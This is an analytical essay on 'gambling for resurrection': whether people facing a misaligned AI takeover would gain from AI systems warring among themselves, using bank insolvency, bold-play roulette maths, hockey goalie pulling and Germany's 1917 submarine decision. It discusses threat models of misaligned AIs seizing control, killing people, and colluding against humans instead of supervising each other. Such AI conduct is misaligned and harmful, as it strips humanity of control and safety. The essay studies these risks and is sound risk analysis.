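# Gambling for resurrection: would people facing a bleak future under AI do better if AI systems fought each other?

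## What would it mean for humanity to gamble for resurrection?

Gambling for resurrection is a term from economics for taking a risky and often bad bet because the safe course already leads to defeat. The usual example is an insolvent bank. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million and holds assets worth only $90 million. If the managers play safe, the bank closes and its owners get nothing. The managers could instead put all $90 million into a venture with even odds of ending at $120 million or at $40 million. On average the venture loses $10 million, so the owners of a healthy bank would reject it. The owners of the insolvent bank still do better with the venture, because they have a half chance of getting $20 million and otherwise get nothing, as they would by playing safe. The depositors, or whoever insures their deposits, pay if the venture fails.

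Economists have used "gambling for resurrection" for decades to mean excessive risk-taking by troubled banks, according to Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, who tested whether such banks really do this or instead try to survive by cutting risk and paying down debt. *Gambling for Resurrection in Iceland*, by Baldursson and Portes, is a history of the country's three major banks, which reported healthy profits until all three collapsed on successive days in October 2008. Political scientists, including George Downs and David Rocke, use the phrase for leaders who prolong or widen a war they are losing because a negotiated defeat would cost them office anyway. In both fields, the gambler's own losses are limited, so past a certain point a worse result is no worse for the person choosing.

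Some people expect misaligned artificial intelligence (AI), meaning AI that pursues goals its makers and the public would reject, to leave humanity somewhere near that floor. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in the *Virginia Law Review* that a mismatch of goals would put people into strategic competition with artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, a system that can match people across most kinds of thinking). Under today's law, they argue, that competition would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. They propose changing the payoffs by giving AI systems legal rights. The gambler for resurrection starts from a more pessimistic assumption, that people will lose to misaligned AI whatever the law provides, and asks whether they would do better if the AI systems that beat them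 were united or at war with each other.

### The two worlds

A unified AI order, in a deliberately broad sense, is a world run by one misaligned AI, or by several that have merged or struck a lasting deal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes several ways such an order could arise. One AI might make a breakthrough and use its head start to dominate every competitor. Several AIs might build a single successor to represent their combined goals, or fuse their minds to avoid the losses of a contest. They might also stay separate and respect each other's property, with no reason to respect anyone else's. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know which of these would happen, and they say it is hard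 to call whether one dominant AI would emerge. They use "a single AI" to mean any amount of powerful machinery that does not seriously compete with itself. In a companion page, *Why did you tell a story with only one AI*, they write that it hardly matters to people whether one AI or a group carries out a plan that harms humanity.

That seems right for the purpose of the gamble, and the number of machines matters little. When stronger parties are rivals, a weaker party can sometimes find a patron, or at least a distracted enemy, but a unified order removes that possibility.

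AI conflict is a world in which powerful misaligned AI systems fight each other, with weapons or by other destructive means such as sabotaging computer networks and power supplies. Writers have imagined such a war very differently. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, describes one overwhelming strike that might take seconds and that engineers would mistake for an unexplained system failure. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, worry about long and ineffectual warfare in which humanity is a civilian casualty. Neither account is based on evidence, since no such war has happened. But people's prospects under AI conflict depend on which is closer to the truth, because a war that lasts seconds gives nobody time to exploit it and one that lasts decades may leave little worth recovering.

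### Several AIs need not be at war

The standard term for a world with several powerful AI systems is "multipolar". Much of the published discussion concerns only whether there are several such systems, which is easy to confuse with whether they are at war. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, whose draft paper asks how likely a multipolar world is, define it as one in which multiple superintelligences (systems far more capable than people) shape the future through "cooperative or adversarial interactions", so the AIs in it need not be at war.

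Most writers who find a multipolar world attractive have a peaceful one in mind. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Millidge, 2026) contrasts a single all-controlling AI with a "stable-ish equilibrium" among many AIs of roughly equal power. *A Dark Forest of ASIs* (Continuations, 2025) argues that two nuclear powers deterred each other where one alone might have used the bomb, and that several superintelligences might likewise hold back from grabbing resources, because a conspicuous AI would invite attack from the others. This deterrence would not require any of the AIs to care about people.

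In a world like that, any safety people have comes from the AIs' fear of war, and an actual war would end that safety. War could also replace the multipolar world with a unified order. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, an attack is any action that permanently disempowers a rival that has not yet mounted a defence. If the leading AI can strike before the next one has its defence ready, one AI is left in charge. On those assumptions, war between AIs is one of the ordinary ways for that to happen.

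Peace among several AIs can also be bad for people, because the AIs may keep it by colluding against human interests. Continuations concedes that a group of AIs might gang up on humanity. For the people living in it, such a multipolar world would be the same as a unified AI order in every way that matters. So an argument that several AIs are safer than one may show only that people should want the AIs to stay separate, wary of each other and unable to strike a deal. It does not show that people should want them to fight.

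### The argument in steps

The case for the gamble runs as follows.

1. If misaligned AI systems take over and form a unified order, people almost surely lose everything.
2. A war among those systems would be more dangerous and less predictable, but it would leave some chance that people recover control of their future.
3. Someone with nothing to lose should take the chance. People who expect a unified misaligned order should therefore prefer AI conflict.

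"Lose everything" could mean losing control of the future or dying out, and people could suffer the first without the second, so it helps to have separate quantities for them. Recovery means that people keep or regain control of their future. Its chance is *r*, and its value is set at 1. Being spared means that people survive without control, perhaps as a tolerated minority on a planet that others run. The chance of that is *a*, and *s* is how good such a life would be, on a scale where 0 is as bad as extinction and 1 is as good as recovery. The subscripts U and C mark the two worlds, so *r*<sub>U</sub> is the chance of recovery under a unified AI order and *r*<sub>C</sub> is the chance in an AI conflict.

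In these terms, step 1 claims that *r*<sub>U</sub> is close to zero, and that either *a*<sub>U</sub> is also close to zero or being spared would be worth almost nothing. Step 2 claims that *r*<sub>C</sub> is higher than *r*<sub>U</sub>. The word "nothing" in step 3 is justified only if step 1 is true. Suppose someone is certain that people will never regain control under a unified order, but thinks there is an even chance that the AIs will let them live, in conditions worth 0.4. That person already has a prospect worth 0.2. A war that offers a one-in-ten chance of recovery and otherwise kills everyone is worth 0.1, so this person should refuse the gamble despite having no hope of regaining control under a unified order.

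The steps call for different kinds of evidence. Step 1 depends on how bad a unified misaligned order would be, and on whether an AI in it would have any reason to leave people alone. Step 2 depends on how people could gain from a war between systems more powerful than they are, and the history of weaker peoples caught between warring powers is some guide. Step 3 raises the most questions, though it looks like common sense. One is the mathematical question of when extra risk helps a losing side. Another is historical, since leaders in failing wars and managers of failing banks have faced versions of the choice, and some of them recovered. A third is who decides. Like the owners in the opening example, who gamble with their depositors' money, whoever set AI systems against each other would be gambling with the lives of people who had never agreed to it and who might put *a*<sub>U</sub> and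 *s* much higher.

The argument first assumes that the default outcome, if nobody gambles, is a unified AI order. Millidge thinks a future with many AIs is more likely than one with a single AI, because returns to intelligence diminish, hardware is slow to scale and competitors stay close behind the leader. If that is correct, the default may already be a divided world, and someone who starts a war to escape unity would be giving up a fairly good position for a worse one. The argument also considers only the unified and divided worlds. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention that people could decline to build power-seeking AGI at all, or could find ways to detect and disable it, though they leave open whether either is feasible. Salib and Goldstein propose a third alternative, AI rights. A gamble that is better than certain ruin may still be worse than one of these alternatives, just as a failing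 bank's managers may sometimes do better to raise new capital than to gamble.

### Who has made this argument

Few writers have made this argument directly about AI, and the phrase "gambling for resurrection" is rare in discussions of AI takeover. The closest thing to a full statement is Wu's 2022 student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*. Wu considers a worst case in which AI rules the earth whether there is one system or many. The AIs first enslave people, later neglect them, and eliminate anyone who gets in the way. Even then, Wu argues, extermination is far less likely with several AIs than with one. An AI may block a rival's attempt to wipe people out if it suspects that the rival would gain more from their extinction. An AI with dangerous rivals may also deal with them first, which gives people time to rebuild their strength in secret. Wu cites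 a Chinese proverb in which a snipe and a clam fight and a fisherman profits. Wu still thinks bad endings are probable, but argues that it is "better to have a choice than no choice".

This comes close to steps 1 to 3, with two important differences. First, Wu gives reasons why *r* and *a* should both be higher among several AIs, but doesn't estimate either or give any historical case beyond the proverb. Second, Wu defines competition as a stalemate in which no AI has the power to destroy or control another, and wants that stalemate to last indefinitely, not to end in an attack. Wu advises countries to compete under agreed rules, partly because an arms race makes domination by a single AI more likely.

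Other writers discuss parts of the argument, often to reject them. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) contains an early version of the dilemma, in which a single system would hold absolute power over humanity, while the interactions of several would be too hard to predict for anyone to be confident they would help. The systems in that discussion serve human owners, however, so the dilemma is about which powerful people to fear. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* rejects the idea, "sometimes floated around", of playing misaligned AIs off against each other, for instance by having them supervise one another. It argues that the AIs could negotiate with each other far faster and more precisely than with people, and would settle their differences at people's expense. If so, step 2 fails early, because the war never starts. In a forum post, A. Nobody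 expects the war to start, but conjectures that a single AI would win and then turn on humans because they could build it a new rival. This conjecture deserves little weight as a forecast, but the gambler still has to explain why the victor of an AI war would treat people any better than a unified order would have.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that several AIs are safer for humanity than one. But they concede that if lasting conflict among the AIs is likely enough, it may be safer to take a one-time risk on a single AI. In their setting the single AI might turn out to be aligned, so unity is the gamble and the divided world is the cautious choice. The argument for AI conflict reverses those roles, and the reversal depends on the assumption that whichever AI comes to rule alone will be misaligned.

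## When does taking more risk help a losing side?

The owners of the insolvent bank could welcome a losing bet because they had a threshold payoff, a reward that depends only on whether a result passes some line, not on how far it falls short. Their line was the $100 million owed to depositors.

Biologists use the same idea for a small bird on a winter evening, which needs enough calories to live through the night. A bird that has just enough should avoid risk, because a loss would kill it. A bird that is short should take risks, because it will starve whether it is short by a little or a lot. *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking* (De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle, 2025) applies this to people, using a model in which they try above all to keep enough to cover basic needs. People just above that level should be careful because they have much to lose, while people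 below it should gamble because they have little to lose. In the model, resources below that level still have a little value, so a bad enough gamble can leave even someone who is already short worse off.

### How much a losing side should pay for risk

Suppose a result follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with average *m* and standard deviation *d*, so that about two-thirds of results fall within *d* of the average. The chance of passing a line at *T* depends only on (*T* − *m*)/*d*, the number of standard deviations from the average up to the line. If the average is 0 and the line is at 2, raising the standard deviation from 1 to 2 raises the chance of passing from 2.3% to 15.9%, because the line is then one standard deviation above the average instead of two.

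A riskier course usually also lowers the average. If it lowers this gambler's average to −2, the line is four units off, which is again two spreads, and the chance is back at 2.3%. Doubling the spread therefore makes up for a drop of exactly two units in the average. If the average fell by only 1, the chance would still rise, to 6.7%, but if it fell by 3, the chance would drop to 0.6%. In general, extra spread helps a side only if, for each unit of spread added, the average falls by less than the number of spreads by which the side is now short. So the further behind a side is, the larger the drop in average it can accept for the same increase in spread.

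More spread lowers the chance of passing for a side whose average is already above the line. With an average of 4 and the same line at 2, doubling the spread from 1 to 2 cuts that chance from 97.7% to 84.1%. A side that expects to finish exactly on the line has an even chance whatever the spread, so extra spread alone cannot lift a losing side's chance above one half.

Skinner (2011), in *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog*, used this arithmetic to work out when a sports team should take risks. In one example, a basketball team makes half of its two-point shots and 30% of its three-point shots. It averages 1 point per attempt on twos and 0.9 on threes, but the variance of its score (the square of the spread) is 90% larger if it shoots only threes. Against an opponent that makes 55% of its two-point shots, the team should switch to threes once it trails by more than about 0.39 points for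 each possession it has left, which is about 4 points with ten possessions to go or 8 with twenty.

The right amount of risk grows with the deficit. Skinner also imagines an American football team that can run for 3 yards (which works nine times in ten), throw for 10 yards (one time in four) or heave the ball 50 yards (one time in fifty). The run gains the most on average, and the heave gains the least by a wide margin. With ten plays left, the team should run if it needs fewer than 28 yards, throw the short pass if it needs between 28 and 49, and try the heave if it needs more. Skinner warns that the bell curve gives a poor estimate of when to start heaving, because it describes the sum of many plays, and a team that relies on the long pass generally needs only one to work. A war between AI systems would also be a single event or close to it, so the bell curve is a fair guide to the direction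 of the effect but gives poor estimates of the actual percentages.

The bell curve can also mislead because its tails never end, so any extra spread slightly raises the chance of passing any threshold, however distant. Real gambles have limits. Suppose the insolvent bank's managers could make only one bet, with even odds of ending at $95 million or $85 million, both less than the bank owes. The bet adds risk but doesn't help the owners, who are wiped out either way. Skinner makes a related point about basketball. A team could widen the spread of its scores by shooting less accurately, since results vary most when half the shots go in, but missing on purpose never improves its chance of winning.

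More variance helps a losing side only if it raises the chance of a good enough outcome. The unpredictability of an AI war is not enough reason to want one, because the uncertainty might only be about which of several AI systems ends up ruling or how long people take to die. Anyone who favors the gamble needs to explain how the chaos would leave people in control.

### Bold play

The classic mathematical treatment of desperate gambling is *How to Gamble If You Must*, a book by Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage. As Shepp (2009) describes the problem, a gambler owes the mafia a debt and will be killed if he doesn't pay it. He has less than the full sum, but he has access to a casino. The problem is how he should bet when every bet loses money on average and he cares only about his chance of reaching the full sum.

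In bold play, a gambler trying to reach a target stakes everything he has at each bet, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* (Schweinsberg, 2004) states the theorem that, for even-money bets with a winning chance below one half, no strategy gives a better chance of eventually reaching the target.

Bold play can greatly improve a losing player's chance of reaching a target. Take a roulette player who has 25 units, needs 100, and bets only on red, on an American wheel where 18 of the 38 pockets are red. Under bold play, the player stakes 25 and, after a win, stakes 50. Red must come up twice in a row, which has a chance of 18/38 squared, or 22.4%. A cautious player who bets 1 unit at a time must get 75 bets ahead, though each bet is slightly more likely to lose than win. Siegrist's exposition *How to Gamble If You Must*,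 named after the book, derives the formula for this case. With *p* as the chance of winning a spin and *q* as the chance of losing it, the chance of turning 25 into 100 is ((*q*/*p*)<sup>25</sup> − 1)/((*q*/*p*)<sup>100</sup> − 1), or about 0.03%. The same formula covers larger fixed bets.

| How the player bets | Chance of reaching 100 | Average final holding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 on every spin | 0.03% | 0.03 |
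| 5 on every spin | 9.6% | 9.6 |
| 25 on every spin | 21.2% | 21.2 |
| Bold play | 22.4% | 22.4 |
| No bets | 0% | 25 |

The wheel keeps about 5.3% of every amount staked, on average, so the player's expected loss depends on the total amount bet before stopping. A player who bets 1 at a time lasts about 474 spins on average, while the bold player is finished after one or two. In a fair game the chance of success would be 25% whatever the size of the bets. Bold play leaves the odds on each spin unchanged and helps only by exposing the player to them as briefly as possible.

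Over a series of small independent gambles, the expected loss grows in proportion to the number of gambles, while the spread of outcomes grows only with the square root of that number, so the expected loss eventually outweighs the spread. Skinner therefore advises an underdog to keep the game short. The Minnesota Timberwolves, a weak basketball team when he wrote, had almost no chance of beating the Los Angeles Lakers over seven games, a decent chance of outscoring them in one quarter, and nearly an even chance over sixty seconds.

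The last column of the table shows that bold play leaves the player with 22.4 on average, less than the 25 the player began with. That is worth accepting for someone whom the mafia will kill for being a penny short of 100, but not for someone who could take the 25 home and spend it. If reaching 100 is worth 1 and keeping 25 is worth *v*, the player should bet only if *v* is below 0.224. The theorem does not determine *v*. Dubins and Savage assumed it was zero and then found the best way to gamble.

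The theorem also requires unfavourable odds. If the roulette odds are reversed, so that the player wins 20 spins in 38, betting 1 at a time turns 25 into 100 with a chance of 92.8%, while staking everything succeeds only 27.7% of the time. Siegrist proves that with favourable bets and a minimum stake, betting the minimum is the best strategy. A player who can gain ground slowly should do so instead of making a large bet, however far behind they are, provided there is time. People worried about AI therefore have reason to examine any option that would improve their position gradually before concluding that only a desperate gamble is left.

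Time may be short, and the target may move. Chen et al. (2012) study a gambler whose target rises with inflation during play, which is roughly the position of anyone trying to catch up with AI systems that keep improving. For unfavourable even-money bets, such a gambler should hurry, and bold play is still the best strategy.

Bold play also need not be best, Schweinsberg reports, if the chance of winning depends on how much the gambler holds. That seems likely in any real struggle, where a side that has lost most of its resources fights at worse odds. A cap on the size of each bet can also make another strategy better. Suppose a gambler has 49, needs 100 and may stake at most 30. Bold play stakes 30. If that loses, the gambler has 19, and three straight wins bring 38, then 68, then 98, just short of the target. A stake of 29 would leave 20 after a loss, and three straight wins would then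 bring 40, 70 and 100. The smaller stake is better when each bet has a low enough chance of winning. So even a desperate gambler may do well to avoid the largest available bet if a smaller one leaves a better second attempt.

### Pulling the goalkeeper

Ice hockey has a clear case where taking more risk helps a losing side. A team that is behind near the end of a game may replace its goalkeeper with a sixth attacker. Art Ross, coach of the Boston Bruins, is usually credited with trying this first, in a 1931 playoff game that Boston lost. Asness and Brown (2018), in *Pulling the Goalie*, worked out when the move is worth making. They come from finance and wanted a lesson about investment risk, but their model is of hockey and uses goals and minutes from the 2015–16 National Hockey League season.

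In hockey, when both teams have a goalkeeper on the ice, each scores in about 0.65% of ten-second intervals. When one team has pulled its goalkeeper, that team scores in 1.97% of them and its opponent in 4.30%. Pulling the goalkeeper therefore triples the losing team's scoring rate but multiplies its opponent's by more than six. On average, the losing team falls another goal behind for about every seven minutes it plays without a goalkeeper. But a team gets no league points for a loss, whether it loses by one goal or two.

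Suppose a team is one goal down with a minute left. At those scoring rates, its chance of scoring the next goal in that minute is about 4% if the goalkeeper stays on and about 10% if he comes off. Taking him off also raises the opponent's chance of scoring next from about 4% to about 22%, but that barely hurts the losing team, which would almost certainly have lost anyway.

With more time left, conceding a goal does hurt the team, because it might have equalised in the ordinary way. To find when a team should pull its goalkeeper, Asness and Brown began with the last ten seconds, where the right choice is obvious, and worked backwards. For every score and time remaining, they compared the expected league points from pulling the goalkeeper now with those from waiting, assuming the best decisions afterwards. A team one goal down should pull its goalkeeper with 6 minutes 10 seconds left, and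 a team two goals down with 13 minutes left. Coaches typically wait until the last minute or so. A team that pulls its goalkeeper at the right time gains about 0.05 points a game over one that never does, or some four points over a season, which is enough to change its place in the standings.

These answers are not very sensitive to the scoring rates. If the losing team scored a quarter less often with its extra attacker, it should still pull the goalkeeper with about four minutes left, and its scoring rate would have to fall by 60% to justify waiting until the last minute. An earlier draft of the paper had both rates badly wrong, at 1.18% and 2.58%, and still put the best time to pull the goalkeeper at 5 minutes 40 seconds from the end. The mistake probably mattered so little because the ratio between the two rates was almost the same as in the corrected version. Earlier studies mostly recommended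 pulling the goalkeeper later than Asness and Brown do, though all of them recommended doing it sooner than coaches did. The closest to Asness and Brown, by Zia Zaman in 2001, recommends doing it with a little over eight or a little over five minutes left, depending on where the puck is.

Asness and Brown think coaches wait to pull their goalkeepers because people judge them partly on how they lose. A coach who pulls his goalkeeper at 0–2 with ten minutes left and loses 0–5 will be widely criticized, while one who loses 1–2 without taking that gamble has lost respectably. Skinner likewise allows that a coach may fear an embarrassing defeat that could cost him his job. For such a coach a heavy defeat is worse than a narrow one, even though the team's league points are the same. The person choosing the gamble and the side that benefits from it have different payoffs, which makes the coach too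 cautious but makes the person choosing for an insolvent bank too reckless.

Outside sport, people follow the logic of the threshold only roughly. De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle tested their model on 472 adults in France and Britain, who answered monthly surveys for up to a year. Each survey offered a series of imaginary choices between a sure sum, from €100 to €700, and an even chance of winning €800. The researchers had predicted that as resources fell, people would first take fewer risks and then, near the bottom, take more. They found that pattern when they ranked people by how likely those people thought they were to lose their job or home or become destitute, but not when they ranked them by income relative to unavoidable bills. This was one survey with hypothetical money, so it is weak evidence. Still, willingness to gamble matched how desperate people felt more closely than it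 matched their finances. In a gamble over AI, people would have no financial records to check that feeling against, and they could easily believe they had nothing to lose when they did.

A hockey coach has advantages that people in an AI war would lack. He can estimate scoring rates from thousands of minutes of play, he can send the goalkeeper back on if his team equalises, and his next game starts at 0–0 whatever happens. Asness and Brown point out that even investors lack this last advantage, because money lost in one quarter is still lost in the next. People who had set AI systems against each other would have no past cases to learn the odds from, and probably no way to stop the war once it had gone far enough to help them.

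### The break-even point for AI conflict

People facing misaligned AI have two thresholds to worry about, unlike a hockey team near the end of a game, which has one, because people can lose control without dying out. As a rough illustration, suppose outcomes follow a bell curve with an average of 0, and that people recover above 2 and die out below −1. With a standard deviation of 1, they have a 2% chance of recovering, an 82% chance of surviving without control and a 16% chance of dying out. Doubling the standard deviation changes these chances to 16%, 53% and 31%. The extra risk makes both recovery and extinction more likely, so whether it helps depends on how good it is to survive without control.

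If the line for survival is at +1 instead, extra spread makes both recovery and survival more likely, so the gamble looks good on both counts. People who think, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that AI of this kind would kill everyone are assuming this case. The two camps may agree completely about how dangerous a war would be and disagree only about which side of the survival line people start on.

The quantities *r*, *a* and *s* turn this into a test. With recovery worth 1 and extinction worth 0, a unified AI order is worth *r*<sub>U</sub> + *s*·*a*<sub>U</sub>, which is the chance of recovery plus the chance of being spared times the value of being spared. AI conflict is worth *r*<sub>C</sub> + *s*·*a*<sub>C</sub>. Conflict is better only if

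*r*<sub>C</sub> − *r*<sub>U</sub> > *s*(*a*<sub>U</sub> − *a*<sub>C</sub>).

The left side is the chance of recovery that the war adds, and the right side is the chance of being spared that it removes, weighted by the value of being spared. If *s* is 0, the payoff is a pure threshold, and any increase in the chance of recovery justifies the gamble. If *s* is 1, control doesn't matter, and people should choose whichever world gives them the better chance of staying alive.

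Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of recovery is 1% and the chance of being spared is 40% under a unified order, compared with 5% and 15% under conflict. Conflict then raises the chance of recovery by 4 points and lowers the chance of being spared by 25 points, so it is the better option only if *s* is below 4/25 = 0.16.

| | Value if *s* = 0.1 | Value if *s* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unified AI order | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 | 0.01 + 0.12 = 0.13 |
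| AI conflict | 0.05 + 0.015 = 0.065 | 0.05 + 0.045 = 0.095 |

Someone who puts *s* at 0.1 should prefer the war, and someone who puts it at 0.3 should prefer the unified order. Both accept the same probabilities, including a rise in the risk of extinction from 59% to 80%.

Suppose humanity could choose between a guaranteed life as a tolerated minority that will never again run its own affairs and a lottery with a 16% chance of full recovery and an 84% chance of extinction. Someone who finds the two equally good has an *s* of 0.16. Many people would surely take the guaranteed life, so their *s* is higher and, on these figures, they should refuse the war. Others might prefer the lottery, depending on what the guaranteed life is like. Slavery, as in Wu's worst case, is much worse than being left alone.

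The break-even value is also very sensitive to the probabilities. If the chance of being spared under a unified order were 20% instead of 40%, the war would reduce that chance by only 5 points, and conflict would be the better choice for anyone with an *s* below 0.8. If the chance were 60%, the break-even value would drop to about 0.09. If the war raised the chance of recovery to 3% instead of 5%, with everything else as before, it would drop to 0.08, and the person who put *s* at 0.1 would have to change sides. Nobody can estimate any of these probabilities to within two points, so the test can't give an answer with much confidence unless the numbers are lopsided. It is useful for showing which disagreements matter. Arguments about desperation usually understate how much the result depends on the chance of being spared under a unified order, because saying that people have "nothing to lose"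 assumes that chance is zero.

If people were *more* likely to be spared among several AI systems than under one, the right side of the test would be negative, and conflict would be the better option at any value of *s*, as long as it did not reduce the chance of recovery. Wu believes something similar, but about a lasting stalemate rather than a war. Someone who accepts this doesn't need to gamble for resurrection, because they think the divided world is safer.

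The scale so far has extinction at the bottom, but conflict could also lead to a fate worse than extinction. If conflict makes such a fate 2 percentage points more likely, with that probability taken from extinction, then at *s* = 0.1 the gamble is no longer worth taking when that fate is rated below −0.75.

In roulette, wins and losses add up, so a long run of small bets brings the average result. Similarly, if AI systems had a series of minor clashes, none big enough to loosen their joint hold on the world, people would go on losing ground at the usual rate. But some gambles don't add up like that. Suppose ten groups of people each make an independent attempt to exploit a war between AI systems. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and failure does no harm, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%. If each attempt instead has a 10% chance of provoking the AIs into exterminating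 everybody, the chance that all ten pass safely is only about 35%. Each group could therefore judge its own risk acceptable, even though the combined risk is one that none of them would have accepted.

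## Did the gamble work for leaders who were losing wars?

Wartime leaders have faced a choice between sure defeat and a bad bet, and minutes, memoirs and diaries record how two governments chose. In January 1917 Germany's leaders decided to sink merchant ships without warning, although they expected this to bring the United States into the First World War against them. In 1941 Japan's leaders decided to attack the United States, although they had no plan to conquer it. Both gambles failed, and both governments seem to have misjudged the safe course as well as the risky one.

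### Why a losing leader fights on

Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, treat the relationship between citizens and a wartime leader as a principal-agent problem, in which one person acts for others who cannot fully check the work. The leader knows more than citizens do about how a war is likely to go, and citizens cannot tell whether their leader is adventurous or timid. If they forgave every defeat as bad luck, an adventurous leader could start foolish wars and blame misfortune each time, so they remove leaders who lose. That discourages reckless wars, but it can also prolong a war that is going badly. If a leader expects to lose office by making peace, fighting on does not put the leader's office at any greater risk, and the leader may continue a war that well-informed citizens would want to end.

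*Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey 2008) models how a leader can have reason to gamble even when everybody knows how the war is going and the leader has no personal taste for danger. The leader cares only about holding office, which is worth 1, while losing it is worth 0. To stay, the leader needs the support of more than half of the "selectorate", the people who have a say in who rules. The better the war turns out, the more likely each of them is to give that support.

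Let *x* be the outcome of the war, from 0 for total defeat to 1 for total victory. Let *n* be the number of people in the selectorate and *y* the chance that any one of them supports the leader. In the simplest case *y* equals *x*. The number of supporters then roughly follows a bell curve, and the leader's chance of keeping office is about

Φ(√*n* × (*y* − ½)),

where Φ(*k*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *k*. Plotted against the outcome of the war, this chance makes an S shape, nearly flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and nearly flat again at the top. On the lower half of the S, an improvement in the outcome adds more to the leader's chances than an equal setback takes away, so risk is attractive. On the upper half, a setback costs more than an equal improvement gains, so the leader avoids risk.

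With a selectorate of 200, a leader whose side is heading for an outcome of 0.4 has about an 8% chance of keeping office. A gamble with even odds of 0.2 and 0.6 has the same average outcome and raises that chance to 46%. A leader heading for 0.6 has a 92% chance, and an even gamble between 0.4 and 0.8 would cut it to 54%. (The formula is a rough one. Near an even split it makes the vote about twice as uncertain as it would be with 200 independent supporters, so the true curve is steeper, but it has the same shape.)

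The losing leader's best gamble is more dangerous than the even one. Goemans and Fey show that it has only two possible results, and for a leader on the lower half of the curve, one of them is total defeat. For a leader heading for 0.4, the best gamble is a 65% chance of about 0.61 and a 35% chance of 0, which raises his chance of keeping office to 62%. He is almost sure to lose office at 0.4 anyway, so a result of 0 leaves him hardly worse off. With the average fixed, a worse bad result also makes the good one more likely.

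In the rest of the model, two such leaders negotiate. Goemans and Fey apply it to Britain and Germany, and using those names makes it easier to follow. The British leader can offer terms or gamble. If he offers terms, the German leader can accept them, or reject them and gamble. If the British leader gambles, the German leader can make the result riskier but not safer.

Each of the British leader's supporters backs him with probability *x*, the British share of the stakes. Each of the German leader's supporters backs him with probability α(1 − *x*), where a higher α means the German public is easier to satisfy. The British leader needs half the stakes for an even chance of survival. If α is 0.75, the German leader needs two-thirds, so no division can give both leaders what they need. If α is 1.25, the German leader needs only 40%, which leaves a tenth of the stakes to bargain over.

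Goemans and Fey's main theorem holds when the selectorates are large enough. Suppose the war is going so badly that the German leader expects to lose office. If α is above 1, the British leader offers terms just good enough to make the gamble not worth taking, and the German leader accepts. If α is below 1, the British leader would have to concede too much to prevent the gamble, so he makes an offer he knows the Germans will refuse and lets them gamble. If the German leader is instead doing well enough to stay in office, he adds no risk, and the British leader gambles if he himself is losing.

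The model is simple: it assumes that war costs nothing, that leaders can choose any gamble with the right average, and that only one side can make offers. Goemans and Fey argue that leaders who gamble would still do so if war had costs, because they strictly prefer gambling. They also expect the main results to hold under more complex bargaining, though they did not work this out. They point out that the public would do better if it could promise not to punish leaders who started from a bad position, but it would have no reason to keep that promise after a bad result.

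### Germany's submarines in 1917

Before the war the Socialists had become the largest party in the German parliament, but the landowners, industrialists and officers who dominated the state refused to share power with them. According to Goemans and Fey, this left the spoils of war as the only reward Germany's rulers could offer the public for its sacrifices. They planned to settle Germans on annexed land and to make defeated enemies pay for the war, so that they would not have to raise taxes. Generals, industrialists and professors warned that an "insufficient peace" would bring down the monarchy. British leaders could offer political reform instead, and a 1918 law more than doubled the electorate and gave the vote to women over thirty. In the model's terms, α was below 1.

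Germany's leaders had concluded as early as November 1914 that they could not win if their enemies stayed united. By the end of 1916 their attack at Verdun had failed and they were even more pessimistic. Erich Ludendorff, who ran the army with Paul von Hindenburg, later wrote of that time, "If the war lasted our defeat seemed inevitable". An Austro-Hungarian diplomat reported that the Germans saw no prospect of success if they fought on after 1917.

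On 18 December 1916 US President Woodrow Wilson asked all the warring powers to state their peace terms. The next day David Lloyd George, in his first speech as British prime minister, demanded "complete restitution, full reparation, effectual guarantees". The guarantees he wanted were chiefly the end of Prussian militarism and of the military caste behind it. British leaders knew that Germany's leaders would refuse, because the terms would have removed them from power.

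On 28 December the British cabinet also heard that Germany would probably return to unrestricted submarine warfare from March. The prime minister and the heads of the army and navy understood the danger this posed to a country that depended on shipping. But the head of the army, William Robertson, had assured Lloyd George that Britain would win in the end, though probably not in 1917. To remove the German leaders' reason to gamble, Britain would have had to grant them gains that they had little prospect of winning on the battlefield, and it preferred to face the submarines. If people ever became able to threaten a desperate gamble against misaligned AI systems, those systems might likewise decide that they would lose less by facing the gamble than by offering people tolerable terms.

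In Berlin the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had long opposed the submarine campaign as an all-or-nothing bet that risked Germany's existence as a great power. Karl Helfferich, the interior minister, had said in August that he could see "nothing but catastrophe" following from it. Germany had tried such campaigns in 1915 and 1916, and had backed down both times when neutral countries, above all the United States, threatened to retaliate. The admirals now promised to weaken Britain so much before American help could arrive that it would negotiate. When Bethmann Hollweg asked where Germany would be if they were wrong, the Admiralty defended the gamble as people with nothing to lose usually do, by pointing to the lack of any alternative. It asked where he expected to be in the autumn if he had not used the submarines and had to beg for peace.

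On 8 January 1917 Hindenburg, Ludendorff and the head of the naval staff agreed to go ahead, and Hindenburg noted, "We count upon war with America". The Kaiser approved the plan at a council the next day, and the campaign began on 1 February. Submarines sank several American ships within weeks. In March the foreign secretary, Arthur Zimmermann, admitted sending a secret telegram that proposed an alliance with Mexico against the United States. On 2 April Wilson asked Congress to declare war.

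Shipping losses peaked that same month, then fell after the British navy began escorting merchant ships in convoys, and Britain never asked for peace terms. Germany fought on until November 1918 as growing numbers of American troops arrived in France. Then revolution broke out, the Kaiser abdicated, and the old order lost power, which the gamble had been meant to prevent.

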